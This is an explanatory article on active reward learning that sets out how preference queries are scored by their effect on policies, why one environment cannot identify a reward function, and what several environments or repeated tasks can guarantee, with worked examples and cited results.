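# Choosing Which Environments a Preference Question Should Be Scored Against

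## What does it mean to score a question by the decisions it would change?

In reward learning, a machine learning system estimates what a person wants from what the person says or does, then acts on the estimate. The person's time is scarce. A simulated robot can repeat a movement any number of times, but somebody has to watch and judge it. Researchers in active reward learning therefore try to make good use of each human answer. Before each question, the system ranks the possible questions using a formula called an acquisition rule and asks the one at the top.

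The formula could measure how much the answer would reduce uncertainty about the person's values, or how much it would improve the system's behaviour. These two measures often agree. They differ when the answer would reveal a fact about the person that wouldn't change what the system does, and whether a fact would change that depends on the environment the system acts in.

### Environments, rewards and policies

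An environment consists of the states a system can be in, the actions open to it, its starting conditions, and the dynamics, which give the probability of each next state after an action. The reward function is separate from the environment and describes numerically what the person values, often with one number per state. The usual assumption is that it stays the same when the environment changes. For example, someone who dislikes broken crockery dislikes it both at home and in a restaurant. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Its value is the average total reward from following it, with later rewards normally counting somewhat less than earlier ones.

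*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) computes a policy's regret in a given environment as the value of the best possible policy minus the value of the policy in use, with both values measured by the person's true reward function. A policy with no regret in one environment can have high regret in another.

If somebody could write down the reward function, the system would not need to ask about it. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, doubt that this is feasible for a household robot or a car in busy traffic, for example, and they add that reward functions that look well defined can still produce unexpected behaviour. So the system has to learn the function through queries, which are any requests for information from the person. It can request a demonstration, in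 which the person shows how they would act in a given environment, or a comparison, in which they say which of two behaviours is better. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour, usually demonstrations.

Kaufmann and colleagues point out that demonstrations need someone who can perform the task well, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. Comparisons avoid both problems, but Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) argue in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a comparison generally carries less information than a whole demonstrated run. Most of the research on learning across several environments uses demonstrations in small simulated worlds, so its results may not carry over to comparisons.

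A single query of either kind does not settle the reward function. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an expert who keeps heading for a particular state, from which chance sometimes carries the expert to one of two others. The expert might value the first state, or might value one of the other two and go through the first to reach it. Because the behaviour fits all three explanations, Ramachandran and Amir keep a probability distribution over reward functions. They start from a prior distribution, assume that the expert is more likely to take an action the more valuable it is under the expert's own reward function, and update by Bayes's rule as they observe actions. The updated distribution is called the posterior, or the belief. A policy's Bayesian regret is its regret averaged over the reward functions in the belief, which a system can compute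 without knowing the true reward function.

### Less doubt or better behaviour

Early large-scale work on comparisons scored questions by how uncertain their answers were. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games, using people's choices between pairs of clips one or two seconds long. To select the pairs, they trained several reward predictors, normally three, on resampled versions of the same answers. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they meant to show, used each predictor to forecast the person's choice, and kept the pairs on which the forecasts varied most. In some tasks this did worse than picking pairs at random. They called the rule a crude approximation and left to later work what they considered the ideal, which was to choose questions by the expected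 value of information, or how much better one can expect to act after learning the answer.

Much of the later work instead refined how doubt is measured. Asking the question with the least predictable answer is a poor rule because, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes, it favours questions that people answer noisily. Bajgar and colleagues found an extreme case in a small grid world with a "jail" that no action leads out of. Every action there is equally good, so the expert chooses at random. A learner using an earlier rule, which looked for states where the expert's actions were unpredictable, could request demonstrations from the jail forever and learn nothing.

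Information gain fixes this by measuring the expected fall in uncertainty about the reward function itself, so noise in the answer doesn't raise a question's score. It remains a standard choice. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared it with two other acquisition rules, disagreement and entropy. Information gain was the only one under which all five learning methods did at least as well as with random questions. But all three rules measure uncertainty, so the result doesn't show how any of them would compare with a rule based on behaviour.

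An example from *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the objection to all such rules. A robot collects food for a person whose tastes it does not know. It can take only four steps, walls block some routes, and more food is always better. The grid holds a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn, and the robot may ask the person to rate any of them. A rule that tries to learn the whole reward function asks about all four. But only two routes could be best, and both pass the cherry while neither reaches the pear. The ratings of the cherry and pear therefore cannot change which route is best, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn.

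*Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020) makes the same point about states that the system cannot avoid, whose reward can be completely unknown and still not worth asking about. Bajgar and colleagues add that a system that only has to act well can stop asking questions in a state once it is clear which of two actions is better there, even if the exact rewards are still uncertain.

Scoring by doubt still has advantages. Sometimes the researcher wants to know the reward function itself, as when biologists study what drives a mouse in a maze. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) also gives a practical argument. It aims to learn how each stakeholder weighs the considerations in allocating donor hearts, and then to reuse those weights as the available policies change. An accurate estimate of the weights transfers to a new set of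 policies, whereas a guarantee of low regret over one set generally does not. So someone must settle where the system will act before a score that counts only improvements in the policy (a policy-aware score) can save questions by ignoring what will not matter.

### The formula for one environment

Take one environment with known dynamics. Write *b* for the current belief, *R* for a reward function drawn from it, and V(π, R) for the value of policy π under R. The best the system can do with what it now knows is

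> U(b) = the maximum, over all policies π, of the average of V(π, R) under b.

Now suppose the person answers query *q* with answer *a*, and write *b|a* for the belief after the update. The system will then choose whichever policy is best under b|a. Before asking, it does not know which answer will come, but its belief implies a probability P(a) for each. The score is

> score(q) = Σ P(a) · U(b|a) − U(b), summed over the possible answers.

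A question's score is the expected value of the best policy after the answer, minus the value of the best policy now. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, give this definition for systems that recommend products, with items in place of policies. They contrast it with methods that reduce uncertainty "for its own sake".

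If the system's belief and its model of how people answer are sound, the score is never negative, because the system can always keep its current policy. The score is zero when the same policy would remain best after every possible answer, even if the answers would make the system more confident in that policy.

The score also equals the expected fall in Bayesian regret. Let V\*(R) be the value of the best policy for someone who knows R. Before the question, the lowest Bayesian regret the system can reach is the average of V\*(R) under b, minus U(b). After answer *a*, it is the average of V\*(R) under b|a, minus U(b|a). The updated beliefs, weighted by the probability of each answer, average to the original belief, so the expected V\*(R) term is the same before and after the question. Subtracting the expected later regret from the earlier regret therefore cancels the V\*(R) terms and leaves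 the expected increase in U, which is the score.

Finding U(b) requires planning for only one reward function, the average, even when thousands are possible. Ramachandran and Amir give a short proof. With known dynamics, a policy determines how often the system will visit each state, and the policy's value is the sum, over states, of visits times reward. The visits do not depend on what the person values, so averaging over reward functions changes only the rewards in that sum. A policy's average value is therefore its value under the average reward function, and the best policy under uncertainty is the one that is optimal for that average. This step would fail if the dynamics were also uncertain and that uncertainty were correlated with the uncertainty about rewards, because the average of a product is not in general the product of the averages.

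The average reward function can differ from the most likely one. Suppose an option is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −3 with probability 0.4, and the alternative is worth 0. The option is better under the most likely reward function, but its average worth is −0.6, so the best policy chooses the alternative.

Bajgar and colleagues object to averages of this sort where mistakes are serious, because a policy can do well on average and still have an unacceptable chance of doing badly. They choose demonstrations to find a policy that, with high probability, performs within a small margin of the best. Their rule is also policy-aware, but it defines improvement differently.

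The formula is also limited because it looks only one question ahead. Suppose an option is worth f + g − 1, where f and g are each +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the alternative is worth 0. The option is worth −1 on average. Learning that f is +1 raises that average to 0, which only ties with the alternative, and learning that f is −1 lowers it. The question about f therefore scores zero, and by symmetry so does the question about g. But if both questions are asked, the option turns out to be worth +1 a quarter of the time, an average gain of 0.25. Viappiani and Boutilier acknowledge that planning whole sequences of questions would generally work better, but this is impractical for all but small problems, and people use the one-step score instead.

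Even one step can take a lot of computation, because each possible answer to each candidate question requires a new belief and a new best policy. *Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2026) therefore treats the exact value of a preference question as intractable in general and uses information gain instead. Lindner and colleagues take an approach between the two. They draw reward functions from the belief, find a good policy for each, pick the two policies whose difference in value is most uncertain, and ask the question that reveals most about that difference. The formula itself is currently used where the problem allows it. *Elicitation-Augmented Bayesian Optimization* (2026) applies it to the choice between asking for a comparison and measuring a design directly, dividing each score by the cost of the action. *Loss-Driven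 Bayesian Active Learning* (2026) argues more broadly that active learning should target the loss one cares about.

### Asking in one place and acting in another

So far, the person has answered in the same environment where the system then performed. In practice, the two environments are often different.

Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, simulate a robotic arm that feeds a patient and has to learn where to hold the spoon. They can collect comparisons on one make of arm, a Sawyer, but want a reward function that works on another, a Jaco. The Sawyer's world is the query environment, where the person is asked or observed, and the Jaco's is the target environment, where the agent's later performance counts. Information gain does not depend on the Jaco. Ellis and colleagues instead score a question on the Sawyer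 by how much the answer would bring the remaining candidate reward functions into agreement about the Jaco's movements. Three versions of this score all beat information gain on three measures of how well the learned reward matched the true one. The answers came from a simulated human tuned to agree with the true reward about 95 per cent of the time, and the measures compare reward functions and do not include regret.

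The query environment affects which behaviours the person can compare or demonstrate, how probable each answer is, and what belief results. The target environment affects U, the value of the best policy in that environment. One can change either environment without changing the other. Kleine Buening and colleagues, for instance, choose the environments in which an expert gives demonstrations, then test the learned reward under dynamics the expert never faced. By contrast, *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023) values a comparison by the expected change in what the system can achieve from its current state, so the target is the system's current situation.

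A system may well have several target environments. The target set contains those that the score takes into account, with weights if some matter more than others. Whether to combine them by an average or by the worst case is a separate decision, but the difficulty that makes it necessary already arises with two environments.

### A running example

There are three outcomes, A, B and C. In environment 1 the system chooses between A and B, and in environment 2 it chooses between A and C. A is worth 0 to the person, and the system knows this. B is worth either +1 or −1, and C is worth either +3 or −3. The four combinations of values are equally likely. The system can ask two questions. Question 1 reveals the value of B, and question 2 reveals the value of C. The person answers directly and truthfully, so for now we ignore what they could reveal just by acting in one environment or the other.

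In environment 1, before any question is asked, B is worth 0 on average, the same as A, so the best policy has an expected value of 0. If the system asks question 1, half the time it learns that B is worth +1 and takes B. Otherwise it learns that B is worth −1 and takes A, for 0. The average is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5, so the score is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. If it asks question 2, it learns about an outcome that environment 1 does not offer, so its belief about B does not change. The best policy is still worth 0, and the score is 0.

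In environment 2 the ranking is reversed. Question 1 doesn't affect the choice between A and C, so it scores 0. Question 2 lets the system choose C when C is worth +3 and A when it is not, for an average of ½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 1.5.

| | Environment 1 (A or B) | Environment 2 (A or C) |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1: what is B worth? | 0.5 | 0 |
| Question 2: what is C worth? | 0 | 1.5 |

Regret gives the same figures. A system that takes A in environment 2 without asking loses 3 half the time, when C is the good outcome, so its Bayesian regret is 1.5. Asking question 2 reduces that regret to zero.

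Information gain, by contrast, is the same for both questions. Each settles a matter that stood at even odds, so each yields exactly one bit in either environment. A rule based on the spread of possible values would rank question 2 higher everywhere, including in environment 1, where the answer is useless. The policy-aware score avoids both mistakes, but only for the environment used to compute it. When it is computed from environment 1 alone, the score for question 2 is zero, and it would still be zero if C were worth plus or minus three thousand.

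The zeros in the table depend on the system's belief that B and C are independent. If it believed instead that people who like B always like C, question 2 would also reveal B's value and would score 0.5 in environment 1. So a score for one environment can happen to reflect some of what matters in another, to the extent that the system's beliefs link the two.

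## Why can one environment not reveal everything a person values?

In the running example, the person told the system directly what B and C were worth. Suppose instead that the system can only watch the person act in environment 1, where the choice is between A and B. The person takes B if it is worth +1 and A if B is worth −1, so one choice reveals B's value. But environment 1 does not offer C, so however long the system watches, it will still consider +3 and −3 equally likely values for C. Its Bayesian regret in environment 2 will still be 1.5.

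No policy in environment 1 leads to C, so nothing the person does there depends on C's value. This is one of several ways different reward functions can produce the same behaviour. Some of these ambiguities are harmless to the system, but others matter as soon as it acts in another environment.

### Different values, same behaviour

Adding the same number to every reward is harmless if the person cannot affect when the task ends. It raises the value of every policy equally, so no choice changes in this environment or in any other of the same type.

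One environment may not reveal how a person compares two options if they never have to choose between them. Suppose a person chooses between A and B on days at home, and between C and D on days at the office. A is worth 2, B is worth 1, C is worth 4 and D is worth 3, so the person takes A at home and C at the office. They would make the same choices if C were worth 0 and D were worth −1. The person can reach C, and takes it every day at the office, but never has to choose between C and A. Watching how reliably the person chooses doesn't help either, because C beats D by 1 under both sets of values. In a new environment that offers A and C, the person would take C, worth 4, but a system with the wrong values would take A, worth 2, so its regret would be 2.

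Lowering C and D together is an instance of potential shaping, which assigns every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. The discount factor γ is the weight on rewards one step later. Over a whole run, the potential added when the agent arrives at a state cancels with the equally discounted potential subtracted when it leaves. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and no action can change that. In the example, the office has a potential of 4 and every other state has 0.

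Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out how much freedom this leaves. They assume a somewhat random expert who chooses action *a* in state *s* with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/λ), where Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The temperature λ sets how random the choice is, from almost always the best action when λ is low to nearly even when it is high. An expert behaves this way when maximising reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices random, which researchers call entropy regularisation. This randomness makes the expert more informative than a flawless one, because their choices reveal how much better the best action is as well as which action is best.

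Even so, suppose the system knows the expert's policy π and the dynamics T perfectly. Cao and colleagues prove that for any function v, giving one number per state, the reward function

> f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ · (the average of v over the next states, under T)

produces exactly the policy π. The last two terms are potential shaping, with v in the role of −Φ. A simple count gives the same answer. With 100 states and 4 actions, a reward function has 400 numbers. The policy supplies only 300, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to one. One number per state stays free, however long the system watches.

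Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examine how sensitive the expert's best policy is to small changes to the reward function in each direction. No number of demonstrations can identify the reward along directions where the sensitivity is zero. The paper attributes these directions to potential shaping and unreachable states. The remaining directions form the environment's identifiable subspace. A learned reward carries over to another environment only if the two environments' identifiable subspaces overlap enough.

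### What a second environment adds

Potential shaping cancels only if one computes it with the right dynamics and discount factor. If either changes, a false reward function that fitted the old behaviour perfectly will usually predict the wrong behaviour in the new environment.

Suppose a person can rest or work. Resting is worth 0. Working is worth −1 now and brings pay worth 4 one step later, and everything after that is worth 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, working is worth −1 + 0.9 × 4 = 2.6 more than resting, and at temperature 1 the person works about 93 per cent of the time. An observer can infer the 2.6 from that frequency but not how much of it comes from the work and how much from the pay, because someone who valued the work itself at 2.6 and the pay at 0 would behave identically. If the same person acts with a discount factor of 0.5, working is worth only 1 more than resting,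 and they work about 73 per cent of the time. The difference fell by 1.6 when the discount factor fell by 0.4, so the pay must be worth 4, and the work itself must be worth 1 less than resting.

Cao and colleagues show that demonstrations under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward function up to a constant. They describe the underlying difficulty as separating immediate rewards from future ones. The second discount factor did this for the worker, but it did not fully determine the reward function. Raising the values of resting and working by the same amount would not change any choice, because nothing leads back to the state in which the person decides. So two discount factors are not always enough, and neither are two sets of dynamics.

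The general condition is that any change to the reward function, apart from adding a constant, must affect behaviour in at least one of the two environments. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains this through shaping. If a non-trivial potential in the first environment and another in the second lead to the same altered reward function, behaviour in both environments fits the altered function as well as the true one. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from Cao and colleagues' version of the condition and add a test that a computer can run. With n states, each environment has n independent directions of shaping, and the test places both sets of directions side by side in one matrix. If the matrix has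 rank 2n − 1, the sets share exactly one direction, the constant, and the reward function is identifiable up to that constant.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite their earlier proof that a reward function must be known up to a constant to transfer exactly to every environment in some full-dimensional set of dynamics. The requirement is strict because it covers every environment in such a set. A target set with a few known members can need much less, just as environment 1 alone never requires the value of C.

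### How different the environments have to be

The rank test gives a yes or no, and it assumes that the system knows the expert's policy exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two states and two actions where that assumption hides the problem. The expert values being in state 1 and is indifferent to state 0. In one environment, the actions don't affect where the expert goes next, so the expert picks at random. In the other, one action in state 0 raises the chance of staying there by a small amount β, so the expert avoids it very slightly. The two environments pass the rank test for any β above zero.

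Under the opposite of the true reward function, state 1 is bad. If β is 0.01 and the temperature is 1, the expert takes the telltale action about 49.8 per cent of the time under the true reward function and about 50.2 per cent under the opposite one. Telling the two apart reliably would take well over 100,000 observed choices. With fewer, a learner could easily settle on the opposite reward function, which would look almost right in both environments. But in a third environment, where the actions do control which state comes next, the learner would keep trying to leave the state the expert wants to be in.

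Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the rank test's yes-or-no answer with an angle. The shaping directions of each environment form a subspace, which is a line or plane through the origin or its equivalent in higher dimensions. Principal angles measure how two subspaces are oriented relative to each other. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later one is found the same way, using only directions perpendicular to those already picked. The first principal angle between two environments is always zero, because both subspaces contain the constant. The second is zero exactly when the rank test fails, and it is tiny when the environments barely pass, as in the example with β.

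The second principal angle, θ₂, enters their main guarantee. Suppose the learned reward function makes both experts' behaviour optimal to within ε. Then in any environment with the same states and actions,

> regret ≤ ε / (c · sin²(θ₂/2)),

where regret includes the bonus for randomness and c depends on the expert's temperature, the discount factor and the size of the problem. If the angle shrinks from 60 degrees to 6, the bound becomes about 90 times looser.

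A single query environment can't guarantee that the learned reward function transfers in general, but it can guarantee transfer to environments whose shaping directions are close to its own. Closeness here means the largest principal angle between the two sets of directions. Part of the error bound depends only on this angle, so more demonstrations don't reduce that part. A researcher limited to one query environment therefore wants it to resemble the target environment. If a second is available, the researcher wants the two query environments to differ from each other.

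They tested the guarantee for two experts in a grid world where wind can push the agent one extra cell. One expert acted in a north wind and the other in an east wind of the same strength. Stronger wind made the two environments more different and increased the angle. With stronger wind, the learned reward function was also closer to the true one and worked better in two held-out environments, one with a south wind and one with no wind but with the effects of the actions swapped. The experiments used between a thousand and a million demonstrations, far more than anyone would ask of a person.

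The trend supports the theory, but the constant in the bound is too large for the formula to be useful for planning. For the usual entropy bonus, the constant contains the factor exp(2R/((1 − γ)λ)), where R is the largest reward, γ is the discount factor and λ is the temperature. When γ is 0.9 and R equals λ, that factor alone is about 485 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and present the results as sufficient conditions for the worst case.

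### What survives unlimited feedback

All these results concern demonstrations. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, prove that other kinds of query, such as asking the person to compare behaviours they would never choose, only partly overcome this limit.

If each step is described by features, such as the colour of a grid cell, the reward can be modelled as a weighted sum of those features, with weights *w*. For any two behaviours, the vector *d* is the first behaviour's feature totals minus the second's. If the person prefers the first behaviour, then w · d ≥ 0. Demonstrations, corrections and emergency stops all reduce to constraints of this form when the person makes no mistakes. What an environment can reveal therefore depends on which vectors *d* its behaviours can produce.

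The theorem compares two environments with the same features and the same true weights. If the second can produce a difference that is not a combination of differences available in the first, then some wrong set of weights agrees with all feedback from the first environment and contradicts feedback from the second. The proof constructs these weights by taking such a difference and removing the part that lies along directions available in the first environment. The remainder, *u*, is perpendicular to every difference in the first environment, so adding any multiple of *u* to the true weights leaves every answer there unchanged. A large enough multiple, with the right sign, reverses an answer in the second.

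In the running example, environment 1 produces differences only in B, and environment 2 adds a difference in C. Let B be worth +1 and C be worth +3. The direction *u* points along C, so moving 6 units down it lowers C's worth from +3 to −3. Every question about behaviours in environment 1 still has the same answer, but in environment 2 the system now prefers A to C.

In that case the reversed answer leaves the person worse off by 3, but the theorem doesn't guarantee any regret. It guarantees only that the wrong weights reverse *some* comparison in the second environment, which could be between two behaviours that nobody would choose. If environment 2 also offered an outcome that the system knew to be worth 10, the system would choose it whatever it believed about C, so a policy-aware score would rightly not penalise the mistake.

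Larian and colleagues also give an example in which the choice of environment does affect behaviour. Two small grid worlds have the same two features, white cells and grey cells, and the same true weights, but different layouts and end points. For each layout, they worked out every set of weights that fits the optimal demonstrations. Every set that fits the first layout also fits the second, but the reverse is not true. Teaching in the first layout therefore produces a reward function that works in both, while teaching only in the second can produce weights that explain every demonstration there but fail in the first.

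The example uses only optimal demonstrations, so it is narrower than the theorem, which allows every kind of feedback. But the example is not unusual. In 200 randomly generated grids of two by three cells, the range of weights that fitted the demonstrations varied widely with the layout. Some layouts left only a narrow range, while a much wider range typically remained in layouts with more grey cells, where different routes collect similar features. Larian and colleagues use these findings to motivate a teaching algorithm that selects environments before it selects questions.

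### From one source to a known target

Sometimes the query environment is fixed and the system knows where it will act. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation, using the example of drivers who give demonstrations on a closed test track for a car that will drive on city streets. The system has expert demonstrations from the source environment, the track. It also has records of what happened after each action in the target environment, the streets, but no rewards or expert demonstrations from there.

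With only one source environment, one number per state remains undetermined. Hao and colleagues select one reward function from all those that fit by assuming an anchor, such as a rule that taking no action has a reward of zero in every state. They say explicitly that this does not resolve the ambiguity. It follows from their equations that a wrong anchor adds a shaping term computed with the source dynamics, which has no effect on behaviour in the source but can change the best policy in the target. In medicine, for example, the no-action anchor is probably wrong, because leaving a patient untreated is unlikely to be equally good in every state of health.

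Once the anchor is fixed, the obvious method is to estimate the reward function from the source and then plan in the target as if the estimate were exact, so any error in fitting the source carries over to the target. Hao and colleagues instead solve the source and target equations together. To a first approximation, this removes the direct effect of that fitting error, but errors in the estimated dynamics remain.

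The experiment compared the methods in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 actions, using 2,500 source episodes and 25,000 target episodes. At the lowest temperature tested, the joint method reduced the mean squared error in the estimated values of target states from 83.4 to 6.7, but regret only fell from 0.171 to 0.168. A variant of the joint method also had a regret of 0.168, even though its reward error was more than three times that of the two-step method. A much better estimate can thus leave behaviour almost unchanged. The experiment did not involve choosing questions, so it provides no evidence on how much a policy-aware score would save.

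### When the assumptions fail

Most of the identification results assume known dynamics, but in practice someone has to estimate them. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that errors in the estimated dynamics cause proportional errors in the estimated angles. An error of 0.01 in an estimated probability can hide a real difference of 0.01 between two environments or make one appear where none exists. The person may also have false beliefs about the dynamics. Someone who avoids a short cut because they wrongly think it is blocked looks just like someone who dislikes it.

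The results also assume that the expert's temperature is known. If it is unknown but the same everywhere, this matters little, because a wrong temperature only rescales the whole reward function, so Hao and colleagues measure rewards in units of the source temperature. A temperature that varies between environments is a much bigger problem. Suppose that the person in the earlier example, who can rest or work, chooses more carelessly under the discount factor of 0.9, with a temperature of 2 instead of 1. Their behaviour then suggests a lead of 1.3 for working instead of 2.6. An observer who assumes a temperature of 1 in both environments combines this with the lead of 1 under the other discount factor, and concludes that the pay is worth 0.75 and the work itself +0.625. A system acting on this estimate would volunteer the person for unpaid work that they dislike.

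Villin and colleagues show that their guarantees still hold when the assumed temperature is wrong, but with an added error proportional to how far the expert falls short of the assumed optimum, which is reassuring only for small departures. A perfectly consistent expert would not solve the problem either. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's bounds get worse as the expert becomes less random, and they expect similar guarantees to be hard to obtain for an expert with no randomness, unless the possible reward functions are restricted.

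Finally, the reward function has to be the same in every environment, which can depend on how it is written. Suppose a person values a cup of coffee at 1 and a spilled cup at 0. Pressing the button on a coffee machine is then worth 0.9 on average if the machine spills one cup in ten, and 0.5 if it spills half of them. The person's values are the same in both cases, but a reward function that assigns one number to "press the button" has to change with the machine. Cao and colleagues use rewards of this type, which lose no generality within a single environment because its dynamics are fixed.

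Attaching the reward to the result avoids that problem but creates new ambiguity. On the reliable machine, a person who valued coffee at 0 and a spill at 9 would also get 0.9 on average from pressing the button. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves a general version of this. If the training data reveal only such averages, a reward function can fit the data perfectly and still assign any value to an action wherever the new dynamics differ from the old. On the unreliable machine, the two people would value pressing the button at 0.5 and 4.5. Watching the same person use both machines, with an alternative of known value to compare against, would show that coffee is worth 1 and a spill 0. But no single value for pressing the button would fit both machines.

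## What can be guaranteed when the tasks are chosen freely, or by someone else?

Two sufficiently different environments can reveal a reward function up to a constant, but someone has to choose them. Some learners can design their own experiments, but a household robot has to take whatever jobs come up. Amin, Jiang and Singh prove guarantees for both cases in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). In repeated IRL, one person faces a sequence of tasks, and the system uses what it learned in earlier tasks to act in later ones.

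The idea goes back to *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016), which considers an experimenter who watches the same agent in several environments, as a psychologist might rebuild a maze to find out what motivates a mouse. Rescaling a reward function or adding a constant to it doesn't change behaviour in any environment, so four states worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same behaviour as four states worth 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. Amin and Singh show that a learner who can set the dynamics freely can identify the reward function, up to such changes, with a small, logarithmic number of experiments. They have to exclude people who are indifferent to everything, because such people may do anything, including what somebody with strong preferences would do, and so no experiment can detect their indifference.

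### One person, changing tasks

Amin and colleagues divide the reward function into θ, the person's own reward, which stays the same in every task, and R, a task reward known to the system. For a self-driving car, R might reward parallel parking, while θ covers courtesy, which is hard to specify. A car that maximised R alone could park neatly but box in its neighbours. The person wants the system to maximise θ + R, and their demonstrations are optimal for that sum. The tasks share their states, actions and discount factor, but the dynamics, starting conditions and R can vary, and the system is given all three for each task. Each entry of θ lies between −1 and +1.

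The task reward also sets a scale for θ. In Amin and Singh's version, doubling every value in θ leaves behaviour unchanged. With a task reward, a driver who puts the harm of boxing in a neighbour at 0.4 would do it for a bonus of 0.5, but a driver who puts it at 0.8 would not. The system may therefore be able to learn θ exactly, apart from a constant added to every state.

Since adding a constant to θ changes no choice, knowing θ up to a constant is enough for every task. It is also necessary. Suppose two reward functions, θ and θ′, differ by more than a constant, and set the task reward to −θ′. For a person with θ′, the total reward is zero in every state, so every policy is optimal. For a person with θ, some state i has a lower total than some other state j. If each person starts in i and can either stay there or move to j for good, only the person with θ has to move. A system that mistook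 θ for θ′ could therefore stay in i and fail at this task.

### When the learner chooses the tasks

Adding the same constant to every state's value makes no difference, so the learner can set the value of one state, the reference state, to zero and measure the others against it. It then builds an environment where, in each of the other states, the person can either stay forever or move to the reference state and stay there. The task reward R is also zero in the reference state, so the person stays in state s if θ(s) + R(s) is above zero and leaves if it is below. The learner controls R(s), so it can find θ(s) by binary search.

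Suppose θ(s) is 0.3. The learner starts with the range from −1 to +1 and each time sets R(s) to minus the midpoint of the range.

| Demonstration | Range before | R(s) | θ(s) + R(s) | The person | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 to 1 | 0 | 0.3 | stays | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | 0 to 1 | −0.5 | −0.2 | leaves | 0 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.05 | stays | 0.25 to 0.5 |

The midpoint is now 0.375, which can be wrong by at most 0.125. Each further demonstration halves the possible error, so seven demonstrations bring it below 0.01. In general, reaching accuracy ε takes at most a constant times log(1/ε) demonstrations, written O(log(1/ε)).

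The number of states does not appear in this formula because the learner runs the search in all of them at once, with a separate R(s) for each. But a demonstration here is a complete policy, or at least a record of how often the person would be in each state. With 101 states, seven demonstrations contain 700 decisions, so searching all the states at once would not reduce the work for a person who had to make those decisions one at a time.

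The learner can use the same environment throughout, despite the earlier finding that one environment leaves a number per state undetermined, because the reward depends only on the state and the person compares every state with the same reference state. In the earlier example, where a person chooses between A and B at home and between C and D at the office, changing the task rewards would reveal exactly how much more A is worth than B, and C than D, but not how A compares with C. Amin and colleagues add that the learner could change the dynamics instead of the task rewards, with a slightly more complex proof.

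### When someone else chooses

Amin and colleagues also study the case where the learner can't choose the tasks. Instead, "nature" chooses each environment and task reward, and can be as unhelpful as possible. The learner proposes a policy for each task. If the policy's regret is below ε, the person accepts it and gives no demonstration. If the regret is larger, the policy counts as a mistake, and the person demonstrates what they wanted.

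No algorithm can be guaranteed to identify θ under these rules. Nature could set the same task every day, and the system would copy the first demonstration and never make another mistake, without learning why the person behaves that way. So Amin and colleagues bound the number of mistakes instead.

Let d be the number of unknown values, one for each state except the reference state. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, d is the number of features, however many states there are. The candidates for θ are points in d-dimensional space, and at first they fill a cube. The system encloses the cube in an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) and treats the ellipsoid's centre c as the best guess. It then proposes the optimal policy for c + R.

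A vector x describes a policy by the share of time it spends in each state, with later steps counting less. The policy's value is (θ + R) · x. Suppose the system proposes x, and the person objects and demonstrates x\*. The system thought x was at least as good, so (c + R) · (x\* − x) ≤ 0. To the person, x\* is better by more than ε, so (θ + R) · (x\* − x) > ε. Subtracting one from the other gives

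> (θ − c) · (x\* − x) > ε.

The task reward has cancelled, so the mistake gives information only about the person. The inequality places θ on one side of a plane through the centre, so the system can discard the half of the ellipsoid on the other side. It then encloses the remaining half in the smallest ellipsoid that contains it and moves to the new centre. A standard result from linear programming guarantees that the new volume is at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))) times the old one. With ten unknown values, each mistake removes at least 4.4 per cent of the volume.

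The volume cannot keep shrinking, because some candidates always survive. Any candidate θ′ on the discarded side has (θ′ − c) · (x\* − x) < 0, and subtracting this from the inequality above gives (θ − θ′) · (x\* − x) > ε. The absolute values of the entries of x\* − x add up to at most 2, since each policy's time across all states totals one unit. So θ′ must differ from θ by more than ε/2 in at least one state. Candidates within ε/2 of θ in every state are therefore never discarded, and even if θ is in a corner of the cube, the set of these candidates contains a ball of radius ε/4.

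The first ellipsoid is a ball of radius √d, so the volume can fall by a factor of at most (4√d/ε)^d. Its logarithm therefore has d · ln(4√d/ε) to lose, and loses at least 1/(2(d + 1)) with each mistake. Dividing the first by the second gives

> number of mistakes ≤ 2d(d + 1) · ln(4√d/ε),

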